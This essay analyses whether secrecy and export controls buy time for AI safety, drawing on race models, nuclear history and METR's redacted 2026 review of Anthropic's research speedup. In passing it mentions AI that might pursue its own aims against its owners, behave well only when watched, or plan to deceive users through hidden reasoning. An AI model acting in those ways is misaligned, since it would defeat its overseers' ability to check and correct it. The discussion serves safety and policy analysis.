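Critics of export controls argue that a company that cannot buy more chips has a strong reason to find methods that need fewer, so restrictions would slow China for a while but leave it with better techniques. Two recent models seem to fit this argument. Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the leading American systems although the company had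 comparatively little computing power.

Neither GLM-5.4 nor Kimi K3 is proof that a chip shortage caused the gains in efficiency. The claim about GLM-5.4 comes from Z.ai itself, and if the American accusations are true, Kimi K3 benefited from restricted chips and from distillation. Anthropic has far more computing power than either model's developer and has also become much more efficient. Developers with plenty of chips also benefit from efficiency, because they can use the computing power they save to train better models.

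A shortage of chips probably changes what researchers work on, so Chinese companies may well lead in some methods of using fewer chips. But they publish many of these methods, and American developers can then apply them with more chips. Shortage can also push a rival towards a worse method, as the lack of pure graphite pushed German physicists towards heavy water.

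## Whether secrecy buys useful time for AI safety

Some people who worry about AI safety want developers to guard their methods more closely. Their argument has four premises:

1. Secrecy lengthens the leader's lead.
2. The leader will spend the added time on making its systems safe.
3. It can finish that work before rivals catch up.
4. The benefit is greater than the harm that secrecy does.

If some of the assumptions behind using secrecy to buy time for AI safety are false, a company or government may still have commercial or military reasons for secrecy, but it can't say that secrecy makes AI safer.

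### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and speed up progress sharply, so the worst safety problems would arrive when developers had the least time to solve them. If American developers led China by one or two years, they could take, say, an extra six months to make the new systems safe, but a lead of only one or two months would force them to keep racing.

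He wanted developers to protect model weights well enough to defeat a foreign intelligence service before models could do AI research. If China stole the weights of such a model, it could automate its own research and the American lead would vanish. He wanted methods protected even sooner because he thought companies were already inventing the ones that would lead to such systems. He estimated that these methods could be worth as much as having 10 or even 100 times the computing power. He wrote that the US government was accepting large costs to make chips perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers, while American companies leaked methods worth just as much.

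Aschenbrenner admitted that tight security might slow a company by 10 percent and put it at a disadvantage against careless competitors. But he argued that if every American company accepted the same rules, the country would keep most of its speed and stop giving its results away. He thought only the government could provide this level of security.

Kaplan's statement that techniques have dominated recent progress supports Aschenbrenner's view that methods are worth protecting. But the lead has been much smaller than the one he thought possible. He assumed that techniques improve efficiency about threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage would be a two-year lead. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, which at that rate is about a twofold advantage. He could reply that the lead stayed small because the methods leaked, as he had warned they would.

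*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the strategy behind his proposal. Supporters of racing tend to assume that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. If so, a conspicuous national effort to guard AI secrets could shorten the time available for safety work by convincing China that it is in a race.

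### How much time secrecy could add

A developer that sells a model is unlikely to gain years by keeping its training method secret. OpenAI's silence about how it trained o1 kept a working method from rivals for four months at most. GCHQ had public-key cryptography to itself for four years, but that is a poor guide because it had no product on sale. Stopping the Soviet spies might have extended the American nuclear lead by a year or two, or not at all. For AI, blocking the main leaks could plausibly add a few months to a lead that is now four to seven months.

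Protecting weights is the part of Aschenbrenner's proposal with the strongest case. It stops a thief from ending a lead overnight, although it does not lengthen the lead. It also does little harm to outsiders, because a company can guard the weights and still publish its research and let independent researchers test the model through its service.

Rivals cannot distil a finished model that its developer holds back, because they have no access to its answers. If the developer also says nothing about the model, rivals do not learn what is possible. OpenAI showed rivals what was possible when it announced o3's results nearly four months before releasing the model. But a developer can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so its lead may grow without outsiders noticing.

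Secrecy makes it harder for developers to agree to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to pace their work and can see a competitor's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the further a company can get ahead before the others respond, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result from a model of two firms, in which hidden capabilities made pacing harder to sustain.

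### Whether a bigger lead makes the leader more careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the idea that a lead lets a team take more precautions. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk), and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

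Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. On this scale, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its project then succeeds with that probability, and success is worth 1 to it. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth only 1 − *e* to the second team. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams, from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The second team holds back as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader can afford a safety level of up to

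*s* = Δ / *e*

and complete safety once its lead is at least as large as *e*.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 and leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If spies cut the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses this kind of reasoning to suggest that people concerned about safety should oppose espionage even if they do not care which developer wins. Spying probably also increases enmity, which in the formula lowers the leader's safety level further.

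The lead in this formula is the leader's margin over the second-best team, which for an American AI company is usually another American company. Google passed GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in a little over three months, well before any Chinese developer did. Keeping secrets from China would not relieve the pressure from American competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. In one case they modelled, two teams have the maximum enmity and their capabilities can differ by up to 2 points. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk. The chance of disaster rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if each also knows the other's. This seems to favour hiding how capable a model is, though they noted that secrecy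 can make it harder to build trust.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, countries that learn one another's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. The two results are compatible because the team with the highest score always wins in the 2013 model, which makes that race as decisive as possible. Today's AI market is much less decisive, since companies in second or third place still find customers. The contest Aschenbrenner expected, in which a few months' lead could give a country a decisive military advantage,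 would be closer to the 2013 model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can use a risky technology at once or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it skimps on safety to gamble on winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

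A simplified example shows why. Suppose a country that waits is sure to lose, while one that rushes has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a win is worth 0, a loss −*e* and a disaster −1, then waiting is worth −*e* and rushing is worth −0.2 − 0.6*e*, so the country will rush if *e* is above 0.5. If it is so far behind that rushing has only a 5 percent chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, it will rush only if *e* is above 0.8. A country that catches up no longer faces certain defeat if it waits, so it has less reason to rush.

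The models differ on close races because they differ on how a laggard can win. In the 2013 model, a laggard can win only by outscoring the leader, and a leader with a big enough lead can deter it from trying. In the later model, a laggard can win by luck with an inferior system. A longer lead might therefore make the leader more careful and its rival more reckless.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which offered a chance to catch up. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a simplified game are a weak guide to how governments would behave, but the result makes it hard to assume that a rival will stay careful as it falls behind.

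### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and it spent a small part of that time trying to prevent an arms race. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, based largely on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities, and once those controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. By the end of the year the talks were deadlocked.

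Meanwhile, the United States kept building and testing bombs. It exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech, and tested more efficient designs in 1948. Its stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to well over 100 in 1949. Congress put the weapons under a civilian commission, which was a real safeguard, but coded locks to prevent unauthorised use did not appear until the 1960s.

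American officials also did not know how much time they had. Five days before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the CIA still thought the most probable date was 1953. A country or company that overestimates its lead in AI may put off safety work until it is too late.

AI developers have a stronger motive to spend time on safety than the bomb-makers had. An atomic bomb could go off by accident, but it could not pursue its own aims against its owners, as some researchers fear advanced AI might. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Two months later, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, while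 preparing to sell shares to the public. This suggests that a leader who wants more time for safety may not take it unless competitors do the same. It does not prove that Amodei was insincere, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down.

### What developers can do in a few months

A developer with a seven-month lead can stop improving its models for seven months, or work at half speed for 14 months, before a rival working at its usual pace catches up. It may have longer if the rival has been relying on distillation, because the pause leaves the rival with nothing new to copy. But if another competitor is only three months behind, the developer can pause for only three months before that competitor catches up.

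A few extra months are enough to run another round of tests before release or to fix faults that testers have already found. They may not be enough to answer an open question, such as how to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it is being watched, because nobody can predict how long such research will take. AI tools may speed it up, but the evidence that they speed up research is strongest for tasks that people can specify clearly and grade. Many safety questions are not like that, so the tools may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

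The timing of the lead matters as well as its length. A three-month lead on today's models does little good if the serious danger comes from models two years away, by which time rivals may have found the secret themselves. Aschenbrenner answered that today's methods will go into those later models. That is true, but a developer would have to keep the methods secret until then, much longer than OpenAI kept o1's methods secret.

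### What secrecy costs

Secrecy rules tend to outlast the emergency that produced them. The historian Alex Wellerstein traces how American nuclear secrecy began as an informal agreement among physicists, became a wartime system and then turned into permanent law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about making nuclear weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power secret by default, no matter who discovered it. Even Britain, a partner in the Manhattan Project, lost access. The rules also covered civilian science, including most of the government's research on fusion power, which stayed secret until 1958. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together without access to secret documents. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar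 information.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had helped explain fission, thought secrecy would make the bomb more dangerous. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project before they used the bomb. He reasoned that the monopoly could not last and that Stalin would distrust allies who had hidden such a weapon from him. He thought an early approach might at least make it possible to agree on controls. That September, Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. In 1950 Bohr wrote an open letter to the United Nations calling for free access to information across borders as a basis for trust.

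Openness might also have failed, because Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies and might have built one whatever the Americans told him. But Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb without giving them blueprints. A government or company can likewise reveal that it has a dangerous capability, and discuss how to control it, without explaining how to build it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. German physicists misjudged graphite partly because they could not compare their result with Fermi's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks publicly. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that secrecy may also make AI systems more opaque, and that harsh measures against spies could drive scientists away from the more conscientious projects.

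### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic faced this conflict in 2026, when it let the evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October, and interviewed staff. METR did not ask to try the models. It controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact confidential information in the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

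The missing evidence matters because the remaining evidence leaves so much uncertainty. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help the public judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue, but it would also show a competitor which bottlenecks to fix first.

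Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Withholding details that would speed up competitors also serves safety if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell how much the safety and commercial reasons each counted, because they cannot see what Anthropic removed.

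METR's access still revealed details that Anthropic's public report had not made clear. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said it was plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

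An evaluator with access to secrets can therefore provide some of the scrutiny that secrecy prevents, though readers have to trust the evaluator. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence. Legislators could then check the conclusions without revealing the details to competitors, provided nobody in Congress leaked them.

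### Sharing safety work while keeping methods secret

Supporters of secrecy can reply that developers should publish what they learn about safety and withhold only what makes models more capable. This works well for some information. For example, a company can report that its model helped testers break into a simulated network, or describe a fault that other developers should look for, without revealing how it trained the model.

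Deciding whether to publish is harder for training methods that make a model both safer and more useful. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI systems do what people intend. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. The method also helped turn language models into popular chatbots, so a developer that withheld everything with commercial value would have withheld it.

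Hiding a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, makes distillation harder, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking that reasoning for signs that the model was planning to deceive its users. A company could let selected researchers read the reasoning in confidence, much as Anthropic let METR see its internal data.

Sharing safety work can also increase risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the problem of risk compensation, in which making a technology somewhat safer may persuade states to use it when they had been holding it back as too risky. Suppose each use has a 30 percent chance of disaster, and no state uses it. An improvement that cuts the chance to 10 percent increases the total risk if it leads even one state to go ahead. If states would have used the technology anyway, the same improvement makes them safer. AI companies already release their models to the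 public, so for models like today's, the benefit of sharing safety work probably outweighs this danger. The danger is greater for a system that developers have so far agreed not to build.

A leader could also trade some of its secrets for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader can trade only discoveries its rival doesn't already have, so secrecy could help bring about such a pact. But each side would also need to check that the other was keeping its promise, and secrecy makes that harder.
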